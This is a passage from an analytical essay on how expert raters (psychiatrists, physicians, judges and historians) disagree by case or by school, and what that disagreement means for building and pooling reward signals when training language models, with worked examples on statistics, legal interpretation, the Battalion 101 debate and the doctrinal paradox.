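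They disagreed most about boundaries. C gave high marks only to replies that explicitly reminded the user that an AI, not a professional, had written them. Almost none did, so C gave 332 of the 360 replies a score of 2. A was satisfied if a reply suggested professional help and did not claim to be therapy, and mostly gave scores of 3, 4 or 5. Jafari and colleagues conclude that all three positions are coherent and clinically defensible, and that more training in the rubric would not remove the differences.

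### A stricter rater or a different standard?

The interviews are good evidence that the psychiatrists had reasons for their scores, but weaker evidence that they disagreed by school, because each framework has only one rater. C differed from A in outlook but also had different training and twice as many years of clinical experience. A second psychiatrist with C's concern for culture might have scored the replies much as A did. The researchers also identified the frameworks after the rating, in interviews meant to explain the scores, so the frameworks are not independent evidence of what caused the scores. By the labels psychiatrists ordinarily use, the three looked rather similar. All listed cognitive behavioural therapy among their methods, and all described their approach as biopsychosocial, meaning they consider biological, psychological and social causes together.

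Stanford's *Study exposes major flaw in AI mental health safety testing* adds that the researchers polled more than 100 psychiatrists at a conference, who split almost evenly on safety, empathy and correctness. That makes it less likely that the original three were unusual. But the poll doesn't show whether the psychiatrists divided by framework. Jafari and colleagues call for replication with more panels.

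Raters also differ in strictness. If A gives two replies 5 and 4 while C gives them 3 and 2, they are two points apart on both replies but agree about which is better. *Noise* (2021), by the psychologist Daniel Kahneman and two co-authors, uses "level noise" for general differences in strictness and "pattern noise" for differences in which cases raters score high or low. Group relative policy optimization, the training method described at the start, subtracts the group's average from each reward, so a constant difference in strictness disappears as long as the same rater scores the whole group. Pattern noise remains because it changes which reply scores highest.

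Both statistics above count a difference in strictness as disagreement, and that difference alone can make alpha negative. Suppose one rater gives every reply a 4 and another gives every reply a 2. Their scores differ on every reply, whereas two scores drawn at random from the pool differ only half the time. Alpha is therefore 1 − 1/0.5 = −1, which looks like total opposition even though neither rater has ranked any reply above another.

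Much of the disagreement about boundaries seems to be of this kind. The three raters' average scores on that factor were 3.82, 3.54 and 2.13. Jafari and colleagues point out that C gave a 2 to 96% of the replies that A gave a 4. This is weak evidence of a direct clash, because C gave a 2 to 92% of all replies. Jafari and colleagues also read the negative alpha as meaning that when one rater scored high, others systematically scored low. The ICC for boundaries contradicts this, because it is tiny but positive, which can only happen if the raters' scores tended, on average, to rise and fall together. C's extreme strictness is still a problem, because with 332 replies tied on the same score, C's ratings give a model very little to learn from.

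C gave the highest scores of the three psychiatrists on the two harm factors, 4.78 for likelihood and 4.73 for severity. Jafari and colleagues take this to mean that C saw the most harm. But in the rubric in their appendix, a 5 means no foreseeable harm. If the psychiatrists used the rubric as printed, C saw the least harm and B, the advocate of engagement, saw the most. C would then be strict about disclaimers and empathy but lenient about harm, a less consistent philosophy than the one the researchers describe.

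The rubric may have caused some of the disagreement over boundaries. A score of 2 was for a reply with no disclaimer that overstepped into diagnosis or treatment. A score of 4 was for a reply that stated its role clearly and recommended professional care where needed. A reply with no disclaimer that did recommend professional care matches half of each description. The raters' remarks suggest that C looked mainly at the disclaimer and A mainly at the referral. If the form had asked separately whether the reply said it came from an AI and whether it recommended a professional, A and C would probably have given the same answers. They would still have disagreed about how much weight a rubric should give to a missing disclaimer, and such weights are one place where a school can affect a reward.

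Asking raters to choose between two replies removes most of the effect of strictness. Beikzadeh, Asadollah salmanpour and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Objective Alignment of Language Models for Personalized Psychotherapy*, asked clinicians to compare replies from two models. Fleiss' kappa, a version of kappa for more than two raters, was only 0.184 for which reply was safer and 0.048 for which was better overall. These figures somewhat exaggerate the disagreement, because most clinicians preferred the same model, which raises the agreement expected by chance. With ties left out, a clinician's choice matched the majority of the others 80.0% of the time on which reply was safer and 65.5% of the time on which was better overall. Still, if clinicians differed only in strictness, they would agree much more than this about which reply is better.

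### A much larger group of doctors

*Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) used far more data. In HealthBench, 186 physicians made 60,896 yes-or-no judgments about whether a reply met a criterion. The judgments covered 29,511 cases, each pairing one reply with one criterion, and physicians disagreed in 22.5% of them. Since 77% of all judgments were "met", chance would produce agreement about 65% of the time, so these figures imply a kappa a little under 0.4.

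To find where the variation came from, Borgohain and Mariathas fitted a model with this form:

$$\text{judgment} = \text{average} + \text{physician} + \text{criterion} + \text{residual}$$

Differences in how lenient doctors are on average accounted for 2.4% of the variance, and differences in how easy each criterion is to meet accounted for 15.8%. Neither explained the remaining 81.8%, the residual. Removing the votes of the seven most unusual doctors lowered the disagreement rate by only 0.06 percentage points. When Borgohain and Mariathas compared 26 medical specialties in pairs, none of the 300 pairs differed significantly in how often doctors disagreed.

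Borgohain and Mariathas treat the 2.4% as level noise and the residual as pattern noise plus occasion noise (one doctor judging the same case differently on different days). That reading overstates the noise, because their model has no term for the case. If every doctor agrees that one reply meets a criterion and another doesn't, the difference between the replies also ends up in the residual.

For yes-or-no judgments, the variance between doctors on the same case is half the rate at which two doctors disagree. That rate is about 22%, so the variance is about 0.11, out of a total of 0.18. Subtracting the small physician share leaves about 0.106 of pattern and occasion noise. The residual is 0.148, so more than a quarter of it comes from differences between replies that the doctors agreed about. Leniency still accounts for only about 4% of the disagreement.

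For 8,526 of the study's cases, physicians had separately classified the user's question by type of uncertainty. A split occurred in 13.2% of cases where they saw no uncertainty, 13.4% where the medicine itself was uncertain, and 28.0% where the question was ambiguous or left out information that the user could have supplied.

Borgohain and Mariathas report these differences as odds ratios. The odds of a split are the chance of a split divided by the chance of unanimity. These odds are 0.28/0.72, or 0.39, with missing information and 0.132/0.868, or 0.15, with no uncertainty. Dividing the first by the second gives an odds ratio of 2.55. For genuine medical ambiguity, the odds ratio is 1.01, which is practically no difference.

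In the Jafari interviews, psychiatrist B said that rating a reply required picturing the person receiving it, "but I might imagine a different person than you do". This suggests why missing information matters. Two doctors with identical standards could disagree about the same advice if one pictured a healthy student and the other a frail widower.

Borgohain and Mariathas conclude that fuller questions could reduce disagreement. This is plausible, but they did not test it by adding the missing facts and asking the doctors again. Any reduction may be modest, because the uncertainty categories explain only about 3.4% of the variation in disagreement. The finding also doesn't rule out disagreement by school. When a question is incomplete, one doctor may believe in asking for more information before advising, while another believes in giving provisional advice at once. This difference in method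 would show up mainly where information is missing. Among the seven groups of criteria, those about seeking context had the highest rate of disagreement, 30.0%.

The odds ratio of 1.01 also doesn't show that doctors agree about contested medicine. These physicians judged only whether a reply met one of HealthBench's consensus criteria, which physicians had already agreed on. Nobody asked them which treatment they would choose. Two doctors who would treat a patient differently can easily agree that a reply admitted the evidence was mixed. If schools differ mainly over which criteria belong in the rubric, using only agreed criteria removed most of their disagreement before the marking began.

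### How a school can hide in the residual

The small physician share looks like the strongest evidence against schools on HealthBench, but it measures only average leniency. It can be zero even when a school is stricter on some cases and more lenient on others.

Suppose two equally large schools of doctors disagree about whether a patient's own account can outweigh a clinical trial. Both judge the same set of replies, half of which favor the patient's account over a trial and half the trial. Each school passes the replies that the other fails.

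| Doctor's school | Reply sides with the patient's account | Reply sides with the trial | Share of replies passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| The patient's account can outweigh a trial | Pass | Fail | 50% |
| The trial always outweighs the patient's account | Fail | Pass | 50% |

Every doctor passes half the replies, so all are equally lenient and the physician variance is zero. If each criterion covers both types of reply equally, every criterion also has a 50% pass rate, and the criterion variance is zero. The total variance of a yes-or-no judgment with a 50% pass rate is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, and all of it is residual. The model used for HealthBench would put the shares at 0% for physicians, 0% for criteria and 100% for the residual.

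Yet all the disagreement in this example is between schools. Doctors always agree with others of their own school and never with doctors of the other. Adding a term for school to the model would not reveal this, since both schools pass half the replies. The model would need a term for the combination of school and type of reply, which would explain all the disagreement.

The example can reproduce the disagreement rate on HealthBench. Suppose the two schools agree on 55% of cases and oppose each other, in the same balanced way, on the remaining 45%. Two doctors picked at random belong to different schools half the time, so they disagree on 22.5% of cases, and the physician variance is still zero. Doctors with private quirks and no schools could produce the same rate.

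There is some evidence against large hidden schools. Borgohain and Mariathas tried to predict which cases doctors would disagree on, using embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent the meaning of a text. They scored each prediction method by how often it rated a disputed case as more likely to be disputed than an undisputed one. Guessing would score 0.5, and the best version that used embeddings of the whole case scored 0.485. If schools disagreed about recognizable kinds of question, predictions based on the text should have been at least slightly better than guessing. But these embeddings came from a general-purpose model, which may miss distinctions that matter to a doctor.

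One could also look for schools by grouping physicians who tend to agree with each other, but the HealthBench data are too sparse for that. In 94.1% of cases, only two physicians gave a judgment, and if the cases had been spread evenly, an average pair of physicians would have judged only about two of the same cases.

### What narrower questions change

Disagreement can fall substantially when researchers change the rating form and train the raters. *VERA-MH Concept Paper* (2025) describes a pilot in which 15 clinicians rated how safely chatbots handled conversations about suicide risk. The clinicians had little training, and the rating options were not clearly distinguished. When two clinicians rated the same conversation, they gave different ratings 57% of the time.

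For a later version, *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response* (Bentley, Belli and colleagues, 2026) used a revised rubric and a form with 30 specific items. Six clinicians were trained, then had their agreement checked and received feedback after every 30 conversations. Krippendorff's alpha was 0.77, and pairs of clinicians now differed about 17% of the time. Suicide was among the most divisive topics for the three psychiatrists in the Jafari study, but this result shows that the topic doesn't by itself prevent agreement.

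But all six clinicians worked for Spring Health, the company that developed the test. Their shared employer and training may have made them, in effect, members of one school. Some of their disagreements were also sharp. The most common kind, 27.5% of all disagreements, was between "best practice" and "high potential for harm". The scoring rule probably contributed, because a single harmful item put a reply in the worst category.

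Reese, Haimes and colleagues (2026), in *Using LLM-as-a-Judge/Jury to Advance Scalable, Clinically-Validated Safety Evaluations*, reduced the judgment to seven yes-or-no questions about replies to people with psychosis. Two raters answered them for 64 replies and reached a kappa of 0.80. One question was whether the reply challenges the user's delusion. When the team wrote it, they decided, with advice from psychologists and psychiatrists, that a challenge should count against the reply. Two raters can agree on whether a reply challenges the delusion even if one of them thinks a gentle challenge is good practice.

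Experts who apply the same standard can still disagree on a broad question. In *Where do LLMs Fall Short in CBT-Guided Affective Reasoning?* (2026), experts assessed replies using principles from cognitive behavioural therapy, a widely used talking treatment. They then said whether they preferred the reply a model had selected, a reply based on a different principle, or neither. They agreed only slightly more than chance, with a Fleiss' kappa no higher than 0.123 for any model tested. They were all applying the principles of one school of therapy, though they may not all have belonged to it.

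Together, these results suggest that doctors disagree case by case, rather than by school, when they apply a standard someone has already chosen. The results are much weaker evidence of how doctors would choose the standard, which is the decision a developer has to make.

### How to test for a school

A proper test would recruit several doctors from each supposed school. The researchers would record each doctor's school before any rating, based on training or answers to questions about method, so that the scores could not influence the labels. All the doctors would then judge the same large set of cases, including types on which the schools' principles predict opposite answers. They would choose between paired replies, so that differences in how strictly they score would not affect the result. Weeks later, they would judge some of the cases again.

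The researchers could then compare how often doctors agree with themselves, with others of their school and with doctors of the other school. The percentages below are invented to show what different results would mean.

| Agreement with own earlier judgment | Agreement within a school | Agreement across schools | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 85% | 60% | The schools have different standards |
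| 90% | 60% | 60% | Each doctor has a personal standard |
| 62% | 60% | 60% | Doctors are inconsistent from day to day |

The psychiatry study could not compare raters within a school, because it had only one rater for each framework. The HealthBench data have no labels for school. Neither dataset includes repeat judgments by the same rater, so we can't tell from either how much of the disagreement is inconsistency. Borgohain and Mariathas think inconsistency might make up 20% to 40% of their residual, but they base this on the breast pathologists who reread their own slides, not on HealthBench data.

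A study of pathologists comes closer to testing whether disagreement follows schools. In *Variability in grading of ductal carcinoma in situ*, van Seijen, Jóźwiak and colleagues (2021) gave 425 slides to nine breast pathologists, three each from the Netherlands, Britain and the United States. The pathologists graded the abnormal cells as low, intermediate or high, following whichever national or international guideline they used at work. Their agreement beyond chance, measured by kappa, was 0.50 overall. Allowing for the guidelines raised kappa only to 0.53, a change that could easily be chance. The rise should have been considerable if the guidelines had caused much of the disagreement. Kappa was 0.58 among the pathologists who used the British guideline and 0.48 among those who used the World Health Organization's.

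Belonging to the same school improved agreement a little in one group and not at all in the other. The test was incomplete, since guideline and country largely coincided and nobody graded the slides twice, but it is still fairly good evidence that most of this disagreement was not between schools.

Pathologists do disagree by school about early cancers of the digestive system. According to *The importance of the concept and histological criteria*, Western pathologists diagnose cancer mainly when abnormal cells have invaded the surrounding tissue, while Japanese pathologists go by how abnormal the cells and their arrangement look, whether or not they have invaded anything. *Current Trends of Artificial Intelligence for Colorectal Cancer Pathology Image Analysis* cites a comparison in which the Western and Japanese classifications agreed on only 3 of 20 colorectal cases. These are schools in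 the full sense because each has a stated rule about what counts as evidence of cancer. Anyone who knows both rules can predict which lesions the schools will disagree about and which school will diagnose cancer. For example, Japanese pathologists will diagnose cancer in a growth with very abnormal cells but no invasion, and Western pathologists usually will not.

The psychiatrists' frameworks have not yet passed a test like that. C's rule about disclaimers is specific enough to test. If it belongs to a school, other psychiatrists who share C's concern for culture should also mark down replies that never mention being from an AI, and psychiatrists who put safety first should not. Jafari and colleagues recommend that experts declare their framework before they start rating, which would identify each psychiatrist's school for the test. The test would also need several psychiatrists from each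 school and some replies that they rate twice.

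## How do lawyers and historians split over method?

Lawyers, like the Japanese and Western pathologists, have stated rules about what counts as evidence, and they have argued over those rules for decades. Historians seldom write their rules down, but two of the best-known books on the Holocaust reach opposite conclusions from much the same testimony, and the two writers have explained which steps in each other's reasoning they reject.

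### What a lawyer may use as evidence

In 1892 the US Supreme Court had to decide whether a New York church had broken federal law by hiring a minister from England. The law banned bringing foreigners into the country under contract to perform "labor or service of any kind". The Court ruled unanimously for the church. One of its arguments went roughly like this:

1. The law bans contracts for labour or service of any kind.
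2. The records of Congress show that it wanted to keep out manual labourers.
3. Therefore the law does not cover a minister.

A purposivist can accept all three steps. A textualist accepts that the second is true but rejects the third. According to a review in The New York Review of Books, textualists agree that the records would show a ban on manual labour only, if judges were allowed to consider what Congress intended. They object that Congress is 535 people and has no single intention. A textualist grading step 2 will therefore give it full marks if told to judge its accuracy, and none if told to judge whether it supports the conclusion.

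The Congressional Research Service (2018) points out that textualism and purposivism conflict most when Congress probably never foresaw the situation before the court. According to Manning (2015), textualists and many modern purposivists share a long-standing doubt that Congress has any real intention about the hard questions that reach judges. The two sides argue instead about which method gives legislatures and courts their proper roles. That is a question about how a democracy should work, so better dictionaries or fuller records can't settle it.

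Facts about Congress still matter to the argument. Manning notes that newer research, including a survey of 137 congressional staff, has challenged the doubt about legislative intent. Katzmann (2012), a federal appeals judge, argues that courts should respect the materials Congress produces while making a law, because Congress considers them essential to understanding the law and government agencies already treat them that way. A textualist could accept this account and still say that Congress voted only on the law's words.

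Originalism is mainly a theory of how to read the Constitution. Originalists hold that the meaning of a provision was fixed when it was adopted. Most now look for the meaning the public would have given the words at the time, while some earlier originalists looked for what the drafters intended. They accept dictionaries, ordinary usage and political debates from the period as evidence. The Eighth Amendment, adopted in 1791, forbids "cruel and unusual punishments". An originalist would reject the argument that a punishment has become cruel because most states have since abandoned it, while a judge who thinks the clause follows changing standards of decency would accept it. Textualists also look for how readers understood the words when they became law, and Justice Antonin Scalia was both a textualist and an originalist. But an originalist can use speeches from the 1780s as evidence of how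 people used a word, while a textualist reading a modern statute usually distrusts speeches in Congress.

The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin gave a general account of such disputes in *Law's Empire* (1986). Lawyers can disagree about facts, such as what a statute says or what a court decided, or they can agree on those facts and disagree about what makes a legal claim true. One of Dworkin's examples is an 1889 New York case about a young man who murdered his grandfather to inherit under the will. The statute on wills made no exception for murderers. The judges agreed on all of this, but most refused to let him inherit and others would have allowed it.

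Some philosophers reply that when lawyers disagree this deeply, there is no existing law to find, and the judges are making new law while talking as if they had found it. Either way, a developer has much the same problem. Supplying missing facts might reduce disagreement between doctors, but it would not have helped the New York judges, who already had the facts.

### What judges say they do

Perhaps few working judges belong wholly to either school. The law professor Abbe Gluck and the former judge Richard Posner interviewed 42 federal appellate judges about how they read statutes. The Volokh Conspiracy's *What Do Judges Think of Chevron?* quotes their findings at length. No judge accepted the label "textualist" without qualification, and some preferred hybrids such as "textualist-pragmatist". All used legislative history, most disliked dictionaries, and very few said they began with the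 text of the statute. But none ranked purpose above text, and only one claimed to begin with purpose.

A rubric that penalized every use of legislative history would therefore penalize something all 42 judges said they did, and a developer could not defend it as a description of how judges reason.

The judges differed most by age, by whether they had worked in Congress, and by whether they sat on the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., which hears many cases about government agencies. Younger judges relied more on fixed rules for reading statutes, while older ones spoke more openly about filling the gaps Congress had left. Gluck and Posner found no significant differences by the appointing president's party, though the sample was small. If these divisions are real, a panel whose members were all young could be badly unbalanced even with equal numbers of textualists and purposivists.

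The interviews are better evidence of how judges describe their method than of how they use it. The law professor Chris Walker warned, according to the Volokh Conspiracy, that the 42 judges may not have been typical, and that some may have adapted their answers to Posner, whose views were well known and who had not always been kind to people who disagreed. The study covered appeals courts, not the Supreme Court, where the justices divide more openly over text and legislative history.

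### What moves their decisions

Sceptics think a judge's method does more to justify a decision than to produce it. *Justice Is Less Blind, and Less Legalistic, than We Thought* (Spamann and Klöhn, 2016) reports an experiment that gives this view some of its most striking support. Spamann and Klöhn gave 32 US federal judges 55 minutes to decide a lightly altered appeal from an international war-crimes tribunal. The briefs concentrated on one simple legal question. Each judge saw one of four versions of the case, which varied a weak precedent (an earlier ruling relevant to the case) and whether the defendant came across as sympathetic, which had no legal relevance.

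The precedent had no detectable effect, although law professors had predicted that it would matter more than the defendant's characteristics. Judges upheld the lower court's decision 45 percentage points more often for one defendant than for the other. Their written reasons discussed the precedent, other legal points and policy, but never mentioned the defendant's characteristics. Anyone scoring those reasons step by step would have seen no sign of the factor that apparently changed the result.

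Spamann and Klöhn (2024), in *Can Law Students Replace Judges in Experiments of Judicial Decision-Making?*, compared the judges, now counted as 31, with 91 students from elite American law schools. Precedent affected the students' decisions and sympathy did not, the opposite of what was found for the judges. The students also consulted the documents differently and wrote different reasons. A developer who hired law students as a cheaper substitute for judges might therefore collect reasoning that follows a different standard, perhaps one closer to what law schools teach. Posner and Saran (2025), in *Judge AI*, later found the students' pattern of decisions in GPT-4o.

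These results need caution because each defendant had only about 16 judges. A gap of 45 points is about seven judges, and the margin of error is roughly 30 points either way. The precedent was also deliberately weak, so a judge could consider it carefully and reasonably decide not to follow it.

Later experiments confirmed only part of the result. Klerman and Spamann (2022), in *Law Matters -- Less Than We Thought*, gave 61 federal judges a car-accident case and found no effect of sympathy and at best weak evidence that the law affected decisions. Spamann et al. (2021), in *Judges in the Lab*, studied 299 judges from seven countries and again found no effect of precedent. The finding that legal sources have a weak influence has therefore held up better than the finding that sympathy has a strong one. However, *Judging the Judiciary by the Numbers* (Rachlinski and Wistrich, 2017), a wider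 review of research on judges, concluded that judges sometimes favour sympathetic litigants.

Holste and Spamann (2025), in *Experimental Investigations of Judicial Decision-Making*, call the measured effect of law "puzzlingly weak" but note that few experiments have tested it directly. They also warn against assuming that any variation the law doesn't explain comes from bias. It could come from legal considerations that nobody measured, just as unidentified schools of thought could explain some of the remaining disagreement among the HealthBench physicians.

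The argument that politics matters more than method draws on a 1989 study by the political scientists Jeffrey Segal and Albert Cover, who rated Supreme Court justices' ideology using newspaper editorials from the time of their nominations. The ratings had a correlation of 0.80 with the justices' later votes in civil liberties cases, where 1 would be a perfect match. This strong correlation doesn't show that method is irrelevant. The Supreme Court hears unusually contested cases, and politics and method are hard to separate because conservative justices are more likely to be textualists or originalists.

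Gluck and Posner offer a little evidence that stated views can affect decisions. They asked judges about *Chevron*, a since-overturned rule that required courts to accept a government agency's reasonable reading of an unclear statute. Most of the judges outside Washington disliked the rule, but all said it bound them, and their opinions showed little sign of the dislike. The exceptions included three especially emphatic judges, who deferred to agencies less than half the time in a sample of their opinions, a lower rate than the others.

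The sceptics have a good case that written reasons are an unreliable guide to what caused a decision, but a weaker one that politics or the facts predict decisions better than declared method does. The experiments varied legal sources and facts but did not compare textualists with purposivists, and Segal and Cover measured ideology, not method. Even if the sceptics are right, a developer still needs a standard for the reasons a model gives, because people may want a court or a model to justify its answer in terms others can check, whatever produced the answer.

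### One police battalion, two explanations

Reserve Police Battalion 101 was a German unit of about 500 men, mostly middle-aged reservists from Hamburg, who took part in the murder of tens of thousands of Jews in occupied Poland. According to The Holocaust Chronicle, the historian Christopher Browning studied the post-war interrogations of 210 of them. His book *Ordinary Men* (1992, excerpted in 2024) came from that research. Daniel Goldhagen used much of the same testimony in *Hitler's Willing Executioners* (1996), along with evidence about camps, other police battalions and death marches. The two men debated the evidence in April 1996 at the US Holocaust Memorial Museum, which published their speeches as *The “Willing Executioners”/“Ordinary Men” Debate* (Goldhagen, Browning and Wieseltier, 1996).

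Browning and Goldhagen both say that the killers were ordinary Germans and that the men of the battalion could refuse to shoot. Before the first massacre, at Józefów, the commander tearfully offered to excuse anyone who did not feel up to it. Browning estimates that at least 80% of the men became killers anyway. Goldhagen argues that they killed because they shared a hatred of Jews that was widespread in Germany and believed the killing was just, though the Nazi state had to organize it. Browning gives more weight to the situation, including the war, deference to authority, and the fear of looking weak in front of comrades. He thinks racism played a part but does not explain the killing by itself.

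Part of the dispute is about which testimony to believe. Goldhagen excludes statements in which killers excuse themselves, unless other evidence supports them. Many of the men had good reason to lie to investigators. Browning would sometimes accept an unsupported statement if it was unusually detailed, or if other testimony showed that such things had happened. One former policeman first told investigators that he remembered only a few minor deportations. Two days later he came back uninvited and said that he had found the shooting at Józefów so repugnant that he deliberately missed the fourth man, then ran into the woods and vomited. Browning finds this believable. In the museum debate, he objected that Goldhagen excludes most evidence of reluctance and then concludes that the killers were willing. This is a serious objection, though a historian who accepts vivid confessions also risks believing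 skilled liars.

Goldhagen and Browning also disagree about what the men said. *A reply to my critics* (Goldhagen, 1996) states that no member of the battalion ever mentioned peer pressure in thousands of pages of testimony. Browning writes that many policemen admitted caring how they would look to their comrades. The two may partly disagree about what counts as mentioning peer pressure, because Goldhagen's book does discuss men who feared being called cowards. Goldhagen argues that if the men feared being called cowards but not being called friends of the Jews, the unit must have agreed that the killing was right. Browning replies that a man might have been thinking only about himself and not the victims. One policeman explained that he thought he could "master the situation" and that the Jews would not escape even if he took no part.

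Browning takes the inference further by drawing on Stanley Milgram, a psychologist whose volunteers obeyed instructions to give another person what they believed were painful electric shocks. Milgram observed that people prefer to explain their behaviour by obedience, because conformity does not excuse them. Browning concludes that conformity probably mattered even more than the policemen admitted. The argument is plausible, but it makes the theory hard to refute, because it can count as evidence both when policemen admit they conformed and when they don't.

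Goldhagen's best evidence is cruelty that nobody had ordered. Men in the battalion requested copies of photographs of its operations as mementos. On a death march from Helmbrechts near the end of the war, one of Himmler's adjutants told the guards to stop killing Jews and to treat the prisoners well. They still killed 275 of the 580 Jewish women on the march, but none of the roughly 600 non-Jewish women who had set out with them. Obedience cannot easily explain that difference. Browning answers that cruelty also accompanied mass killing in Cambodia and Croatia, without a specifically German hatred of Jews. Goldhagen uses other genocides to argue the opposite, pointing out that people readily assume the killers in Rwanda or Cambodia believed in what they were doing, so the comparison alone cannot settle the dispute.

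Browning treats the 14 young Luxembourgers who served in the battalion as something closer to an experiment, because they faced the same situation as the Germans but had not grown up with German antisemitism. A German witness recalled that they took part in every action. Two of the Luxembourgers later wrote accounts that listed many small acts of resistance to the Germans but did not mention Jews. Browning argues that if they had refused to kill Jews, they would have said so. Both historians therefore argue from silence, since Goldhagen relies on the supposed lack of any mention of peer pressure in the interrogations. A rubric that rejected every argument from silence would lower both historians' scores.

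### Scoring the two historians step by step

The table gives five steps from the dispute and how a grader who accepted each historian's standards would probably mark them.

| Step | Browning's standards | Goldhagen's standards |
|---|---|---|
| A. The men could refuse to shoot without serious punishment | Accept | Accept |
| B. A detailed but unsupported account of revulsion is evidence that some men were reluctant | Accept | Reject |
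| C. Fear of looking cowardly could lead men to kill without approving of the killing | Accept | Reject |
| D. Cruelty that nobody ordered shows that the killers thought the killing was just | Reject | Accept |
| E. The killers were typical Germans, so most Germans were prepared to kill for the same reason | Reject | Accept |

Suppose, as a simplification, that Browning's argument has steps A, B and C, and Goldhagen's has A, D and E. Suppose also that a reward model gives 0.95 to a step it accepts and 0.10 to one it rejects. It then multiplies the scores, as the step scorer for competition mathematics did. Trained on Browning's standards, it would give Browning's argument 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95 = 0.86 and Goldhagen's 0.95 × 0.10 × 0.10 = 0.01. Trained on Goldhagen's standards, it would reverse the scores. Averaging the step scores instead would give the favored argument 0.95 and the other 0.38.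 Multiplication suits mathematics, where one false step ruins a proof, but here it would bring an argument's score close to zero because of two disputed judgments about evidence.

Step-by-step grading could still catch factual errors. A grader with the transcripts could check whether any policeman mentioned his comrades' opinion of him, and could lower the score of whichever historian described the record wrongly. The grader would need a separate score for each historian's judgment of what such a remark proves about the man's beliefs.

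Historians who disagree, like the three psychiatrists, do not necessarily belong to different schools. Many specialists rejected Goldhagen's book. A review in The New York Review of Books called it brilliant and contrasted the experts' contempt with the public's eagerness to hear Goldhagen. But The Holocaust Chronicle reports that critics also disliked the book's arrogant tone and thought it less original than Goldhagen claimed. An overall mark from those critics would have mixed these complaints with their views on the evidence.

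### When one theory supplies the answer key

A small experiment with history texts shows how a disagreement about interpretation can become an error in the data. Celli and Spathoulas (2025), in *Cultural Biases of Large Language Models and Humans in Historical Interpretation*, asked people and language models to classify 106 short descriptions of decades, from ancient Rome to modern China. One task used five phases from structural-demographic theory, which explains unrest by how the state, its elites and the general population interact. Another used three phases (rise, apex and decline) from the investor Ray Dalio's account of how empires change.

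Three language models did both tasks, and a different group of three students did each. With five phases, agreement (Fleiss' kappa) was 0.330 among the models and only 0.091 among the students. With three phases, the students agreed slightly more than the models, at 0.253 against 0.228. A further test on 93 descriptions used five phases again, but the instructions suggested a standard sequence of phases as a starting point. The students' kappa rose to 0.258 and the models' fell to 0.274. The students may have agreed more because they started from the same suggested answers, not because they got better at reading history.

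One item described China in the 1960s, mentioning political and social chaos, economic decline and millions of people purged or persecuted. All three students in the first task chose "crisis", and all three in the second chose "decline". Celli and Spathoulas count these answers as Eurocentric bias, because under structural-demographic theory the decade was one of growth, when a new culture brought people together. They say Chinese historians agree. But in 1981 the Chinese Communist Party itself blamed the Cultural Revolution for the country's most severe setback since 1949.

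GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet chose "growth" and "rise", which the researchers took as a lack of bias. But a model could reach the approved answer by following the five-phase instructions, without making any judgment about the 1960s. The instructions said that growth must follow a decade of crisis, and the theory's examples class China in the 1950s as a crisis. If these labels became an outcome reward, training would favour a model that followed the theory over one that accepted the description as given.

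The students were aged 20 to 25 and had no expertise in history, so their disagreements are weak evidence of how historians differ. The judges and historians discussed above were experts, but none scored an AI's reasoning, and no study described here asked lawyers or historians of known schools to score the same AI-written trace. The church case would make a good test item. Textualists and purposivists should agree that Congress wanted to keep out manual labourers, but give different marks to the conclusion that the law does not cover a minister. If they gave the same marks, a lawyer's declared school would matter much less to a reward than the literature on interpretation suggests.

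## What happens when the schools' scores are combined?

If a textualist and a purposivist scored the same trace, the developer would have two scores, but the training methods described so far need one. A pooling rule combines several experts' scores into a single number. The most familiar are the mean and the majority vote. Both can go wrong in ways that are easy to miss, because the pooled number doesn't show whether the experts agreed.

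### A trace that every judge rejects

Pooling scores step by step can reward reasoning that no expert accepts. This problem comes from the doctrinal paradox, a puzzle about courts identified by the law professors Lewis Kornhauser and Lawrence Sager. *Aggregating Sets of Judgments* (List and Pettit, 2002) illustrates it with three judges who must decide whether a defendant is liable for breach of contract. All three accept the legal rule that the defendant is liable (r) exactly when there was a valid contract (p) and the defendant's behaviour broke it (q).

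| | Valid contract (p)? | Breach (q)? | Liable (r)? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge 1 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Judge 2 | Yes | No | No |
| Judge 3 | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

The majority's views are inconsistent, even though each judge's own views are consistent. Two of the three judges say the contract was valid, two say the defendant broke it, and two say the defendant is not liable.

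In a hypothetical example, a developer turns these votes into a process reward for a trace. Each step's score is the share of judges who agree with it, and the reward is the sum of those scores.

| Trace | First step | Second step | Conclusion | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Valid, breach, not liable | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 2.00 |
| Valid, breach, liable (Judge 1) | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.33 | 1.67 |
| Valid, no breach, not liable (Judge 2) | 0.67 | 0.33 | 0.67 | 1.67 |
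| Not valid, breach, not liable (Judge 3) | 0.33 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 1.67 |

The incoherent trace gets the highest reward, although it is the only one that all three judges would call a mistake. If these four traces form a group in group relative policy optimization, the incoherent trace gets an advantage of +1.73 and each judge's own trace gets −0.58. Multiplying the step scores, as the reward model for competition mathematics did, widens the relative gap, with the incoherent trace scoring 0.30 and the others 0.15.

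This happens because the judges marked each step as a separate claim. If they instead marked the conclusion on whether it follows from the earlier steps, all three would give the incoherent conclusion zero, and that trace would fall to 1.33. Judge 1's trace would rise to 2.33, because all three agree that liability follows from a valid contract and a breach. The other two traces would each score 2.00. The reward would favour coherent reasoning, but it would also favour finding the defendant liable, which two of the three judges think is wrong.

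### Why a better voting rule doesn't help

List and Pettit proved that the trouble extends beyond majority voting. Their result covers any group of two or more people who judge two independent claims and also judge whether both are true. No rule for combining the members' views can meet three conditions and also guarantee that the group's views are rational. First, the rule must work for every combination of consistent views the members might hold. Second, it must treat the members alike, so that only the number of votes matters and not who cast them. Third, it must treat the claims alike: only the votes on a claim decide the group's view of it, and the same number of votes always has the same effect. The group's views are rational if it takes a side on every claim, never accepts both a claim and its opposite, and accepts whatever follows from the claims it accepts.

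The contract case shows why. Two judges accept that the contract was valid, two accept that the defendant broke it, and two accept that these are not both true. A rule that looks only at the number of votes has to treat these three claims the same way. If it accepts all three, it contradicts itself. If it rejects all three, it must accept their opposites, including that the contract was not valid and that it was both valid and broken.

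The theorem is about yes-or-no judgments, whereas a reward can be any number. But a model maximizes a sum of separate step scores by taking, at each step, the side that more judges support. A model that learned to do this perfectly would reproduce the majority's answers, including those that contradict each other.

### What each way out gives up

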